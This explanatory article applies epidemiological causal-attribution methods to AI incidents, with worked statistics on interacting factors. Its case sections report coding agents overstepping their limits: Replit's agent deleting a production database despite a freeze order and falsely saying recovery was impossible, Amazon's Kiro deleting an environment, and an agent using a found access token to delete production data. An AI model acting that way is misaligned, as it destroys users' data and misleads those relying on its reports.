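# Attributing AI incidents to causes when contributing factors overlap

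## What does it mean for an AI incident to have several causes?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in some harm, such as lost data or a car crash. Attributing an incident means saying what caused it and, if it had more than one cause, how much each mattered. Companies do this after an outage, and researchers do it across collections of incidents, usually to learn what to change. Attribution is hard because most incidents happen only when several things go wrong together. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, had the same problem with cancer, and the concepts they have been developing for it since the 1970s apply to AI with few changes.

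### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's production (live) database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data, although the agent had told him recovery would not work.

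SaaStr later listed five things that had gone wrong, three of which are relevant to the deletion. Development work used the same database as live data, so the agent could reach real records while it was only supposed to be building. The freeze was only an instruction, which the platform could not enforce. Replit also had no planning-only mode, so the agent could change things even during a discussion of what to do next.

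The two remaining items on the list are the agent's false statement that it could not restore the data and its lack of access to Replit's documentation about backups. Both made recovery slower and more frightening after the database was deleted, but an agent with perfect knowledge of the backup system could still have deleted the database. So anyone listing the causes of an incident first has to decide which outcome they are explaining, which here is the deletion.

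The agent's own behaviour is the fourth contributing factor. It ran destructive commands without permission, apparently after some database queries had come back empty. Why it did so is much less clear. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's answer to Lemkin, that it "panicked instead of thinking", but a language model asked for an explanation will generate a plausible one whether or not it matches what happened inside the model.

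### What counts as a cause

In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) give a working definition of a cause of disease that suits incidents equally well. A cause of an event is something that came before it and without which the event would not have happened when it did, if everything else had stayed the same.

A factor can be a cause of an incident even if a similar incident would have happened later without it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin kept using the platform and found that it could not guarantee to run a unit test (a routine automatic check on a piece of code) without deleting a database. He might therefore have lost data the following week anyway, but the shared database and the unauthorised commands would still be causes of the deletion in July.

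Under this definition, a cause need not be unusual, recent or anybody's fault. Such a cause differs from the "proximate" cause that lawyers often want to single out, which has a more direct connection to the outcome or more responsibility for it. Everyday speech also singles out one cause. In Rothman and Greenland's example, people say that a switch turned on the light, although the wiring, power supply and bulb were just as necessary. They say this because the switch is usually the last thing to act and the only one that anyone has to touch. The agent's command in the Replit case is like the switch. In the AI Incident Database's public record of the case, *Incident 1152*, an automatic classifier has entered "AI" as the main cause. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same deletion and treats agent failures as failures of whole systems, in which the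 model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority.

### Sufficient and component causes

In 1976, Kenneth Rothman proposed a precise model of how causes combine. A *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions and events that together make the outcome inevitable. "Minimal" means that if any member is removed, the rest no longer produce the outcome. Each member is a *component cause*. Epidemiologists often draw a sufficient cause as a pie with one slice per component, and the disease begins when the last slice is in place.

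Rothman and Greenland illustrate the model with a broken hip. Someone suffers a head injury that permanently disturbs their balance. Many years later they walk along an icy path, fall, and break a hip. The old injury and the ice are both component causes. Others might be the person's shoes or weight, the lack of a handrail, or a strong wind. The injury and the ice acted together even though years separated them, because acting together in this model means only belonging to the same sufficient cause.

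The Replit deletion has much the same anatomy:

| | Broken hip | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| In place long before | Head injury that disturbed the person's balance | One database for development and live data |
| Circumstances on the day | Ice, wind, unsuitable shoes | Queries that came back empty |
| Missing barrier | No handrail | No freeze that the platform could enforce |
| Last event | A step on the icy path | The agent's destructive commands |
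| Unknown components | Perhaps something in the person's gait | Whatever in the model led from empty queries to deletion |

The last row matters. Rothman and Greenland say that most, and sometimes all, of the components of biological effects are unknown. Chance also plays a part with language models, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and might have done something harmless on another run. "Inevitable" therefore has to mean inevitable given that random draw, which makes the draw another component.

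Under this model, prevention doesn't require a complete list of causes, because every component of a sufficient cause is needed and removing any one blocks it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". That was a sensible repair whether or not anyone knew why the agent had issued the commands.

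"Categorically" is a stronger claim, though, because an outcome can have several sufficient causes, and blocking one leaves the others open. Lemkin's trouble with the unit test suggests a second route to losing a database, one that doesn't involve empty queries. A repair closes every route only if it removes a component they all share, which epidemiologists call a *necessary cause*. A shared database is a good candidate, but it may not quite qualify. Replit's documentation now describes separate production databases for published apps. But according to the same documentation, publishing an app also applies any structural changes made with the agent in development, including deleted tables, to the production database. So there is still a narrower route to the live data, which requires a person to publish the app.

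As Rothman and Greenland point out, most identified causes of disease are neither necessary nor sufficient, but removing them can still prevent a good deal of it.

### Jointly needed causes and redundant causes

Two causes of an incident are *jointly needed* if they produced it only in combination, so that removing either would have prevented it. Epidemiologists call this synergy. Two causes are *redundant* if each would have produced the incident without the other.

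Several causes seem to have been jointly necessary for an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and the usual requirement for a second approval did not apply. If this account is right, narrower permissions or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the deletion, and a second person with the power to refuse very probably would have too.

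Amazon rejected the story. It attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. The second claim is surely true. An engineer with the same excessive permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand, which would be another sufficient cause of the same kind of outage. But this shows only that AI is not a necessary cause of such outages in general. To show that the agent was not a cause of this outage, Amazon would have to argue that the environment would have gone down at that moment whatever the agent did, and its statement doesn't argue that. Amazon treats user error and AI as rival explanations, but a misconfigured role and an agent that uses it can both be parts of one sufficient cause.

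Clear cases of redundancy are harder to find in public accounts, partly because people have little reason to look for a second cause once one explains everything. In a possible case from August and September 2025, users complained that the answers from Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and the company traced the complaints to three separate infrastructure bugs. According to the dates in InfoQ (2025), two of these bugs overlapped for one model, Sonnet 4. A misconfiguration corrupted some of its output from August 25 to September 2, and a routing error affected 16% of its requests in the worst hour of August 31. Someone who used Sonnet 4 heavily that day could have run into both bugs on different requests and concluded that the model had deteriorated, when either bug might have been enough to create that impression. The number of such users is unknown, and the redundancy is an inference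 from the dates, but it fits Anthropic's remark that the reports "didn't point to any single cause".

Redundancy also exposes a weakness in the definition of a cause. This user would still have had bad answers if either the routing error or the misconfiguration alone had been absent, so the definition, read literally, wrongly implies that neither bug was a cause. The usual solution is to test the two as a pair, because the bad answers disappear when both bugs are absent. The distinction also affects repairs. When causes are jointly needed, fixing whichever is easier is enough to prevent a repeat by that route, but when they are redundant, both must be fixed.

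"Jointly needed" and "redundant" describe causes in a particular incident. Two factors may both be needed to cause harm in one incident, while one of them may be enough in another.

### From one incident to many

A single incident can show that a factor mattered in that case, but estimating how much it matters in general requires counting across many incidents. Epidemiology has a few terms for this.

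An *exposure* is the presence of a factor in a session, a system or a person, whether or not an incident follows. Every Replit user whose app ran on a shared database was exposed, including those who never lost a record. A *rate* is the number of incidents divided by the *denominator*, which is the number of sessions, uses or people at risk. Epidemiologists commonly count cases per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person observed for one year. For an AI agent, a natural equivalent is incidents per 10,000 sessions.

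The *attributable fraction* is the share of incidents that would not have happened had a factor been absent. For a single factor, among the exposed, it is

attributable fraction among the exposed = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁

where R₁ is the rate in sessions with the factor and R₀ is the rate that *the same sessions* would have had without it. Nobody can observe R₀ directly. Analysts borrow it from other sessions that lack the factor, and the result is only as good as the match between the two groups. If people who give an agent wide access also tend to give it harder jobs, some of the difference in rates is due to the jobs. The formula also gives a net figure: if a factor prevents some incidents while causing others, the two partly cancel.

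### The coding-agent example

Real incidents almost never come with all these numbers, so an invented case will have to supply them. It resembles something that happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume that held the production database. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, tells the story for Railway, the company that hosted the data. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's programming interface carried out deletions at once with no way to undo them, although the same action in its dashboard allowed 48 hours for a change of mind. The founder's account, as Tom's Hardware's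 *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays it, has the same two elements, a token with blanket permissions and an interface that never asked for confirmation. (He wrote it believing that months of data had gone for good. Railway later recovered the data.)

In the invented example, a company offers a coding agent that sometimes destroys a user's files. Two factors are of interest. Some users give the agent *broad permissions*, so that it can change or delete anything in their account and not only in the current project. And some have *no confirmation step*, so that the agent doesn't wait for a yes before it deletes something. The company runs 100,000 sessions a month:

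| Factors present | Incidents per 10,000 sessions | Sessions per month | Incidents per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Broad permissions only | 3 | 20,000 | 6 |
| No confirmation step only | 2 | 20,000 | 4 |
| Both | 12 | 10,000 | 12 |
| All sessions | | 100,000 | 27 |

Suppose the four groups are otherwise alike, so that the differences between their rates are due entirely to the two factors. In practice, this would be the hardest thing to establish.

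The incident rate is three times as high in sessions with broad permissions alone as in sessions with neither factor. But far fewer sessions have broad permissions alone, so the incident log shows similar counts, with six incidents in that group and five in the group with neither factor. Someone with only the log might conclude that permissions hardly matter.

The 10,000 sessions with both factors had 12 incidents a month. With narrow permissions and still no confirmation step, they would have had 2, the rate in the third row, so ten of the twelve incidents would not have happened. The fraction attributable to broad permissions is therefore (12 − 2)/12, or 83%.

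The 83% means that ten of the twelve incidents would not have occurred without broad permissions, though it doesn't identify which ten. It does not mean that permissions were 83% responsible for each incident. The figure also applies only to this group, not to broad permissions in general. Rothman and Greenland stress that the strength of a cause depends on how common the other causes it acts with are. Where users have a confirmation step, for example, the same permissions raise the rate only from 1 to 3.

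Each of the three real companies chose a repair that did not require a different model. Replit separated the databases, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, and Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface. The company in the example has engineering time for only one change this month, and must decide whether to narrow the agent's permissions or add a confirmation step for everyone who lacks one. The 83% covers only a tenth of the sessions, so it is weaker support for starting with permissions than it looks, and nobody has yet calculated the equivalent figure for the confirmation step.

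## Why do the shares of different causes not add up to 100%?

In the 10,000 sessions with both broad permissions and no confirmation step, the coding agent caused 12 incidents a month. With a confirmation step and the same broad permissions, those sessions would have had 3, so 9 of the 12 incidents, or 75%, are attributable to the missing step. Broad permissions account for 83% of the same 12 incidents, which brings the total of the two shares to 158%.

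The arithmetic is fine. Rothman and Greenland get a similar total from invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Suppose again that the differences are entirely causal. Smokers who drink have 12 cases. If they had not smoked, they would have had 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12, or 75%. If they had smoked but not drunk, they would have had 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%.

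Nine and eight make 17, but there are only 12 cases, so some cases must be in both counts. In those cases, smoking and alcohol were both needed.

Without smoking or alcohol, these people would have had one case, so 11 of the 12 cases (92%) depend on at least one of the two habits. This is the *joint attributable fraction*, the share of cases that would not have happened if several named factors had all been absent. If neither habit ever protects anyone, all 17 counts fall within those 11 cases, so at least six cases are counted twice. For the coding agent, 10 + 9 = 19 counts fall within 11 incidents, so at least eight incidents needed both factors.

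### How high the total can go

If an incident needed five factors to happen, each has an attributable fraction of 100% and the total is 500%. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum has no upper limit. In the Replit deletion, the shared database, the unenforceable freeze and the agent's commands add up to 300% if each was necessary. Adding the empty queries would make it 400%. The total therefore depends partly on how many separate factors the investigator divides the incident into.

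Rothman and Greenland also retell an older example about yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl that requires both the right genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in only one of them and call it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, will attribute the trait to diet. Each farmer picks the factor that varies on their own farm, but the trait is 100% due to genes and 100% due to diet. Companies that use AI agents could easily disagree in the same way. One that runs a single model in many configurations will tend to attribute its incidents to configuration, while one that tries several models in the same configuration will tend to blame the model.

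Totals far above 100% also occur in real health statistics. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) lists how much of the European Union's ischaemic heart disease in 2019, measured in healthy years lost to illness and early death, was attributable to each risk factor. Diet and high blood pressure each account for 56%, and high LDL cholesterol accounts for 48%. With eight other factors, the total is 269%.

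Part of this overlap arises because some factors cause others. A poor diet can raise blood pressure, so the same heart attack may be attributable to both. Similarly, if a vague instruction leads an agent to look for an access token, and the agent uses the token to delete a database, the deletion counts toward the shares of both the instruction and the token.

### The argument that other causes leave no room

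Expecting shares to add up to 100% can lead to mistakes, as Rothman and Greenland illustrate with a dispute from the late 1970s. An unpublished paper by US government scientists had attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics subtracted the percentages caused by smoking, diet and alcohol from 100%, and argued that this left far less than 40% for work. Their argument works only if every case of cancer has a single cause.

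*Estimates of the Fraction of Cancer in the United States* (Bridbord, Decoufle and colleagues, 1978) was more careful than its reputation suggests. It mentioned 20–40% as work's share of cancer deaths only as a hypothesis that national statistics did not contradict, and concluded that the share might be 20% or more in the coming decades. It also anticipated the rebuttal. Earlier estimates had mostly been between 1% and 5%, and one of the higher ones, a ceiling of 15% for men, rested partly on excluding lung cancer because smoking caused 90% of it. But most of the lung cancers attributable to asbestos are probably also attributable to smoking. Bridbord and colleagues wrote that any percentage accounting of the causes of cancer "well exceeds 100%".

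The government scientists were right about the logic, but their estimate was probably much too high. In *The causes of cancer* (1981), the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto provisionally attributed 4% of US cancer deaths to work. Their main objection was to how the risks had been applied, not that other causes left too little room for work's share. According to Havender, in *Politicians Make Bad Scientists*, they complained that the government scientists had taken risks measured in small groups of workers with very heavy exposure over many years and applied them to everyone with any exposure at all. Doll and Peto thought this made the risks more than ten times too large.

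Havender's essay is a polemic against regulators, but the 1978 paper supports much of its complaint. Bridbord and colleagues assumed a smaller risk for workers lightly exposed to asbestos. For five other substances, however, they multiplied the excess risk from published studies by the number of workers exposed, while conceding that some of those workers might have had less exposure than the people studied. Later work has also produced low figures. In *Occupation and cancer in Britain*, Rushton, Bagga and colleagues (2010) attributed 5.3% of British cancer deaths in 2005 to work.

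The critics reached roughly the right answer with a bad argument, which can just as easily give a wrong one. In their European figures, Plass and colleagues attribute 73% of the burden of lung cancer to tobacco, 10% to high blood sugar, 9% to air pollution, 6% to other environmental risks and 4% to diet. These shares already total 102%. If shares had to fit into 100%, no lung cancer in Europe could be due to work, yet Plass and colleagues attribute 23% to occupational risks in the same table.

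Likewise, a company that traces 80% of its agent's incidents to bad permissions cannot infer that the model's behaviour contributes to at most 20%. To challenge a large share, the company has to examine the rates and exposure counts used to calculate it. For example, someone might have measured the incident rate among users who leave an agent unsupervised all day, then applied it to everyone who had ever tried the feature.

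### From the exposed sessions to all sessions

A company choosing a repair needs shares of all 27 incidents, not just of the twelve in sessions with both factors. For a single factor, the usual tool is a formula that Morton Levin published in 1953 in a paper on lung cancer:

attributable fraction in the population = p(R − 1) / (p(R − 1) + 1)

p is the proportion of sessions with the factor, and R is the relative risk, which is the rate with the factor divided by the rate without it. The formula follows from setting the rate without the factor to 1. Sessions with the factor then have an excess rate of R − 1. Averaged over all sessions, the excess rate is p(R − 1) and the total rate is 1 + p(R − 1).

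In the coding-agent example, 30,000 of the 100,000 sessions have broad permissions, so p is 0.3. Those sessions had 18 incidents, a rate of 6 per 10,000. The other 70,000 had nine, a rate of about 1.29 per 10,000. R is therefore about 4.67, and the formula gives 1.1/2.1, or 52%.

A direct count gives almost the same answer. Narrowing permissions would lower the rate from 3 to 1 in 20,000 sessions and from 12 to 2 in another 10,000, which prevents 4 + 10 = 14 of the 27 incidents. To one decimal place the direct count gives 51.9% and Levin's formula 52.4%. They differ because sessions with broad permissions also lack a confirmation step slightly more often than other sessions do, so a simple comparison blames permissions for a little of the harm that the missing step does. Epidemiologists call this confounding. As Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, point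 out, Levin's formula is guaranteed to be valid only without it. When the rates for all four groups are available, it is safer to count directly:

| Change | Incidents prevented per month | Share of all 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permissions | 4 + 10 = 14 | 52% |
| Add a confirmation step | 2 + 9 = 11 | 41% |
| The two results added together | 25 | 93% |
| Actually making both changes | 4 + 2 + 11 = 17 | 63% |

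The 93% figure is in one respect more dangerous than the 158% figure because it looks like a plausible forecast, while nobody would believe that two repairs could prevent 158% of incidents. A manager who relied on the 93% would expect two incidents a month after both repairs but would get ten.

The joint fraction is 63%, and the remaining ten incidents have other causes. Some methods divide the 17 preventable incidents between the two factors so that the shares add up, but they need an extra rule for splitting the incidents that required both.

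### When the shares fall short

Redundant causes produce the opposite error. Suppose an agent's software can have two faults, and either is enough to corrupt a user's files. The corruption rate per 10,000 sessions is 0 with neither fault, 10 with either one alone, and still 10 with both.

In sessions with both faults, repairing only one leaves the rate at 10, so each fault has an attributable fraction of 0%. Repairing both lowers the rate to zero, so the joint fraction is 100%. An engineer who tested each repair alone would conclude that neither fault mattered.

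Over all sessions the gap is smaller, because some sessions have only one fault. If the groups are as large as in the coding-agent example, 20 incidents have only the first fault, 20 have only the second and 10 have both. Repairing only one fault, whichever it is, prevents 20 of the 50 incidents, or 40%. The two shares therefore add up to 80%, although repairing both faults prevents all 50 incidents. The missing 20% is the ten incidents with both faults, which neither repair prevents on its own.

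Milder versions of this occur in medicine. *Have We Been Underestimating Modifiable Dementia Risk?* (Welberry, Tisdell and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study of infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. The risk of infection rose with both age and drinking, but the two together added less than the sum of their separate effects.

A large set of incidents may well include some with jointly needed causes and others with redundant ones. The double counting of the first group and the omission of the second partly cancel, so even a total of exactly 100% is no evidence that each incident had just one cause.

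### Exposures that never coincide

Shares can fail to add up to the joint share even when nobody has both factors, and so no case should be counted twice. Erren and Morfeld give an example in which 20% of people have one exposure, which doubles the risk of a disease, 30% have another, which triples it, and nobody has both. Using Levin's formula, they get fractions of 0.167 and 0.375, which add up to 0.542, although the joint fraction is only 0.445.

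The discrepancy comes from how Erren and Morfeld use the formula. In a group of 100 such people, where each unexposed person contributes one unit of risk, the 50 with neither exposure contribute 50 units, the 20 with the first contribute 40, and the 30 with the second contribute 90, for a total of 180. Removing the first exposure takes away 20 units, or 0.111 of the total, and removing the second takes away 60, or 0.333. These fractions add up to the joint fraction, 0.444 (Erren and Morfeld's figure of 0.445 differs because of rounding).

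Levin's formula gives 0.167 for the first exposure because it divides the 20 units by 120. That denominator omits the other 60 units, which come from the second exposure. Erren and Morfeld say they assume no confounding, but exposures that never coincide are heavily confounded because everyone with the second exposure is in the comparison group for the first.

The general point, that attributable fractions need not add up to 100%, is still correct. The example instead shows that a total can be wrong even when no causes act together, because someone calculated each share as if the other factors did not exist. A company could easily make this mistake if it takes each cause's share from a separate investigation.

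### Multiplying instead of adding

The usual repair is to combine the shares by multiplication. If removing one factor prevents a share *a* of incidents and removing another prevents a share *b*, the formula for the joint fraction is

joint fraction = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Removing the first factor leaves 1 − *a* of the incidents, and the formula assumes that removing the second then prevents the same share *b* of those that remain. The formula extends to any number of factors, and with positive shares the result never exceeds 100%. For the eleven rounded heart disease shares, which add up to 269%, it gives about 97%, before any correction for factors that work through one another.

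Welberry and colleagues explain that the product formula assumes the factors occur independently of each other in the population and that their effects multiply, so that a factor which doubles the risk does so whether or not the other is present. In their example of ten people, two smoke and five have hearing loss, including one person with both, as chance alone would predict. Smoking multiplies the risk of dementia by 1.6 and hearing loss by 1.9, so the person with both has 3.04 times the baseline risk. The separate attributable fractions are 10.7% for smoking and 31.0% for hearing loss. The product formula gives a combined fraction of 38.4%, the same figure obtained by adding up the ten people's risks individually.

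The formula also works for Rothman and Greenland's smokers who drink. Smoking multiplies their rate by 4, alcohol multiplies it by 3, and the two together multiply it by 12. The fraction attributable to smoking is therefore 75% and the fraction attributable to alcohol is 67%. The formula combines these into 11/12, which is exactly the fraction attributable to the two together.

For the coding agent, the formula gives 1 − (13/27)(16/27), or 71%, but the true figure is 63%. The formula assumes that the two factors occur independently and that their effects multiply. The first assumption is nearly true. If the factors were independent, 9% of sessions would have both, and the actual figure is 10%. Most of the error comes from the second assumption. Broad permissions triple the incident rate and a missing confirmation step doubles it, so sessions with both should have 6 times the baseline rate,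 but they have 12 times. If they had 6 times, the formula would give 53% and the true figure would be 52%, which is close enough for practical purposes.

Narrowing permissions leaves 13 incidents a month. Under the product formula, the confirmation step should then prevent 41% of those, about five. It would really prevent only three, because many of the deletions it would have caught were possible only with broad permissions.

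The formula can fail completely when causes are redundant. In the sessions with two faults, each fault has a share of 0%, so the formula gives a joint fraction of 0% when the correct figure is 100%.

The formula's accuracy on real data is disputed. *Low- and middle-income countries demonstrate rapid growth of type 2 diabetes* cites validation studies in which the formula agreed with the true combined risk. But *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* uses it for lack of a better method and calls the assumption of independence "likely to be an oversimplification", because promoting handwashing is unlikely to work where there is too little water. An organisation's safeguards may well depend on each other in the same way, since a confirmation step, for example, is of little use if nobody reads the request.

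The choice of method can change the joint fraction considerably. For twelve modifiable risk factors for dementia, the product formula gives 69%. A widely cited estimate of 40% comes from a variant that gives less weight to factors that tend to occur in the same people. Welberry and colleagues object that if effects multiply, such clustering should raise the joint fraction, because more people have the especially harmful combinations. They assume instead that the excess risks add, and get 56%.

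All three figures start from the same prevalences and relative risks for the separate factors, so we can't tell from those inputs which figure is right. Welberry and colleagues instead use a meta-analysis of people with different numbers of risk factors. Compared with people who had none, people with one had 1.20 times the risk of dementia, people with two had 1.65 times, and people with three or more had 2.21 times. The second factor raised the risk by more than the first, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% figure. For the coding agent, the corresponding evidence is the incident rate in sessions that have both broad permissions and no confirmation step.

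## Can data show whether two causes worked together?

In the coding-agent example, twelve incidents a month occurred in sessions with both broad permissions and a missing confirmation step, and at least eight of them required both factors. That figure came from comparing incident rates without examining individual incidents. Rates can therefore prove that two causes worked together, but they usually can't show exactly how often, and sometimes they don't reveal joint action at all.

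### Response types

Imagine running one session four times, with the same user, task and random draws: once with both factors, once with each factor alone, and once with neither. The pattern of incidents across the four runs is the session's *response type*. There are 16 possible patterns, but only six if neither factor ever protects, meaning that adding it never prevents an incident:

| Response type | Neither factor | Broad permissions only | No confirmation step only | Both |
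|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | – | – | – |
| Needs both | – | – | – | incident |
| Either suffices | – | incident | incident | incident |
| Only permissions matter | – | incident | – | incident |
| Only the missing step matters | – | – | incident | incident |
| Happens anyway | incident | incident | incident | incident |

A real session runs only once, so three of its four outcomes remain unknown. An incident in a session with both factors could belong to any of the last five types. The log may record that the agent deleted files outside the project, which narrow permissions would have blocked, but it can't record what the agent would have tried next if blocked. We can identify an incident's type only when neither factor was present, because it must then be the type that happens with or without them.

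### Identical rates from different types

Comparing groups of sessions supplies the missing outcomes on average, but very different mixtures of types can have the same averages. Pearce and Greenland (2023) show this in *On causal and preventive interdependence* with a cohort of two people and two exposures. Suppose that either exposure is enough to make the first person ill, while the second falls ill only with both. Either exposure alone then makes one of the two people ill, and the two exposures together make both ill.

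Suppose instead that the first person responds only to the first exposure and the second person only to the second. The rates are still 0% with no exposure, 50% with either one alone and 100% with both. The separate effects add up to the combined effect, which looks like independence. The exposures did act independently in this version, but in the other version one of the two people needed both.

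The two types in the first version cancel out. The person for whom either exposure suffices counts towards both separate effects but only once towards the joint effect. The person who needs both counts towards neither separate effect. If no factor ever protects, the general rule is

needs both − either suffices = r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀

where r₁₁ is the rate with both factors, r₁₀ and r₀₁ are the rates with only the first and only the second, and r₀₀ is the rate with neither. The rate r₁₁ contains all five types that can end in an incident. Subtracting r₁₀ and r₀₁ takes away the types in which one factor is enough, but it takes away "either suffices" and "happens anyway" twice. Adding r₀₀ restores the second of these, and the first remains with a minus sign.

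### Tests for joint action

If the right-hand side is above zero, some incidents must have needed both factors. For the coding agent, it is 12 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 8, so some of its incidents must have needed both, provided the rates are right and neither factor ever prevents an incident.

The second condition is strong. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out that it can't be verified from data and has to rest on knowledge of the subject. They find it plausible for smoking and lung cancer, but not for alcohol and stroke, since alcohol may cause strokes in some people and prevent them in others. The condition is doubtful for coding agents because a tighter restriction might occasionally provoke a harmful workaround. In the PocketOS case, for example, the agent went looking for an access token after a problem with its credentials.

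A stricter test works without the condition:

r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ > 0

Of the 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions with both factors, at most 3 would also have happened with broad permissions alone, and at most 2 with the missing confirmation step alone. That leaves at least 7 that neither factor alone would have produced, so the coding agent passes this test too.

If a factor can prevent incidents as well as cause them, some of those seven might also have happened with neither factor present. Subtracting r₀₀ as well accounts for this possibility and leaves 6, so at least six of the twelve incidents would have happened with both factors present and under no other combination.

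Studies of disease often report only relative risks. Dividing every rate by r₀₀ puts the first expression in terms of relative risks, and the thresholds for the three tests become 0, 1 and 2. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of diarrhoea in people infected with rotavirus, the parasite *Giardia*, or both. Rotavirus alone multiplies the risk by 2.63, *Giardia* alone by 1.13, and the two together by 10.72. The expression then equals 10.72 − 2.63 − 1.13 + 1 = 7.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.13 to 18.92, so even the lower bound is above all three thresholds.

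The coding-agent company would find it harder to rule out chance, because it has only 27 incidents a month. If incidents occur independently, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 15.5 for the first result (8) and from about −0.5 to 14.5 for the stricter result (7). One month of data would barely pass the first test and would fail the second, because the second interval includes zero. Two months at the same rates would pass both.

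Even with unlimited data, failing a test doesn't show whether two causes worked together. For example, the two-person cohort scores exactly zero on the first test whether or not anyone needed both exposures.

Passing the tests doesn't show that the factors affect each other, either. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops in two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One factor raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second stage to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. These figures pass all three tests, although neither factor changes what the other does. Broad permissions and a missing confirmation step may well work like this. One would make the agent more likely to attempt a harmful deletion and the other would make the deletion more likely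 to go through, and some incidents would still need both.

### Testing with only an incident log

There is also a test that needs no denominators, which matters because many organisations have a list of incidents and no count of the sessions that went well. If the two factors occur independently of each other among all sessions, then among the incidents

(both × neither) / (first only × second only)

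equals r₁₁r₀₀ / (r₁₀r₀₁), the extent to which the joint effect exceeds the product of the separate effects. Provided that neither factor on its own lowers the rate, a value above 1 shows joint action if no factor ever protects, and a value above 2 shows it without that condition. Geneticists are fond of this shortcut because a person's genes often have nothing to do with, for example, whether they live with a smoker.

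The coding agent's log gives (12 × 5) / (6 × 4) = 2.5, but the correct value from the rates is (12 × 1) / (3 × 2) = 2. The log's value is too high because the two factors are not quite independent, and that small dependence is enough to lift it above the stricter threshold. In practice the dependence could be much larger, since people who switch off one safeguard probably tend to switch off others. The shortcut would then indicate joint action where there is none.

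### How many incidents needed both

With all four rates, and if neither factor protects, it is possible to work out how much the data leave open. Let *e* be the number of incidents per 10,000 sessions for which either factor would have sufficed. The rates then determine every other type:

| Type | Number among the 12 incidents | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Happens anyway | 1 | 1 |
| Only permissions matter | 2 − *e* | 1 to 2 |
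| Only the missing step matters | 1 − *e* | 0 to 1 |
| Either suffices | *e* | 0 to 1 |
| Needs both | 8 + *e* | 8 to 9 |

The first row is the rate with neither factor. Broad permissions alone add 2 incidents, which must be ones where only permissions matter or where either factor is enough (*e*). The missing step alone adds 1, which must be one where only the missing step matters or where either factor is enough, so *e* is at most 1. Therefore, between 8/12 (67%) and 9/12 (75%) of the incidents needed both factors, and at most 1/12 (8%) would have happened with either factor alone.

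More sessions would make the rates more precise but would not determine *e*. The shares of the six types must add up to 100%, so there are five unknowns but only four rates. If factors can also be protective, there are more possibilities to distinguish using the same four rates. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* counts nine possible classes of sufficient cause for two factors.

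An exact count of jointly caused cases therefore depends on an extra assumption. In an invented cohort of people who smoke and work with asbestos, Pearce and Greenland count 21 of 35 lung cancers as jointly caused. They assume that there is nobody for whom smoking alone and asbestos alone would each have been enough to cause the cancer. Without that assumption, the same risks are consistent with any number from 21 to 25.

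Occasionally the rates are enough to determine how two causes combined. For the two redundant software faults that corrupt files, the first expression is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10. The only mixture that fits is one in which either fault alone would have been enough in all ten incidents.

A company choosing a repair can ignore *e*. Narrowing the permissions prevents the incidents that needed both factors and those where only permissions matter, a total of (8 + *e*) + (2 − *e*) = 10 incidents for any value of *e*. The value of *e* matters more to someone who wants to explain the incidents or divide responsibility for them between the factors.

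### Using a second outcome to fill the gap

In *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, Luo, Li and colleagues (January 2026) try to find the missing number by adding a second measurement that differs between the types. For a coding agent, this might be the amount of data lost. If the losses for each type of incident follow their own bell curve, the losses in sessions with both factors form a mixture of five bell curves. Statistical software can estimate each curve's share of the mixture, which is the share of that type. Sessions with only one factor contain fewer types, which makes it easier to match each curve to its type.

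Luo and colleagues apply the method to men screened in Telemark, Norway, in 1982 and 1983:

| Lung cancers | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 6 of 5,057 (0.12%) | 5 of 749 (0.67%) |
| Smokers and ex-smokers | 118 of 12,383 (0.95%) | 141 of 3,130 (4.5%) |

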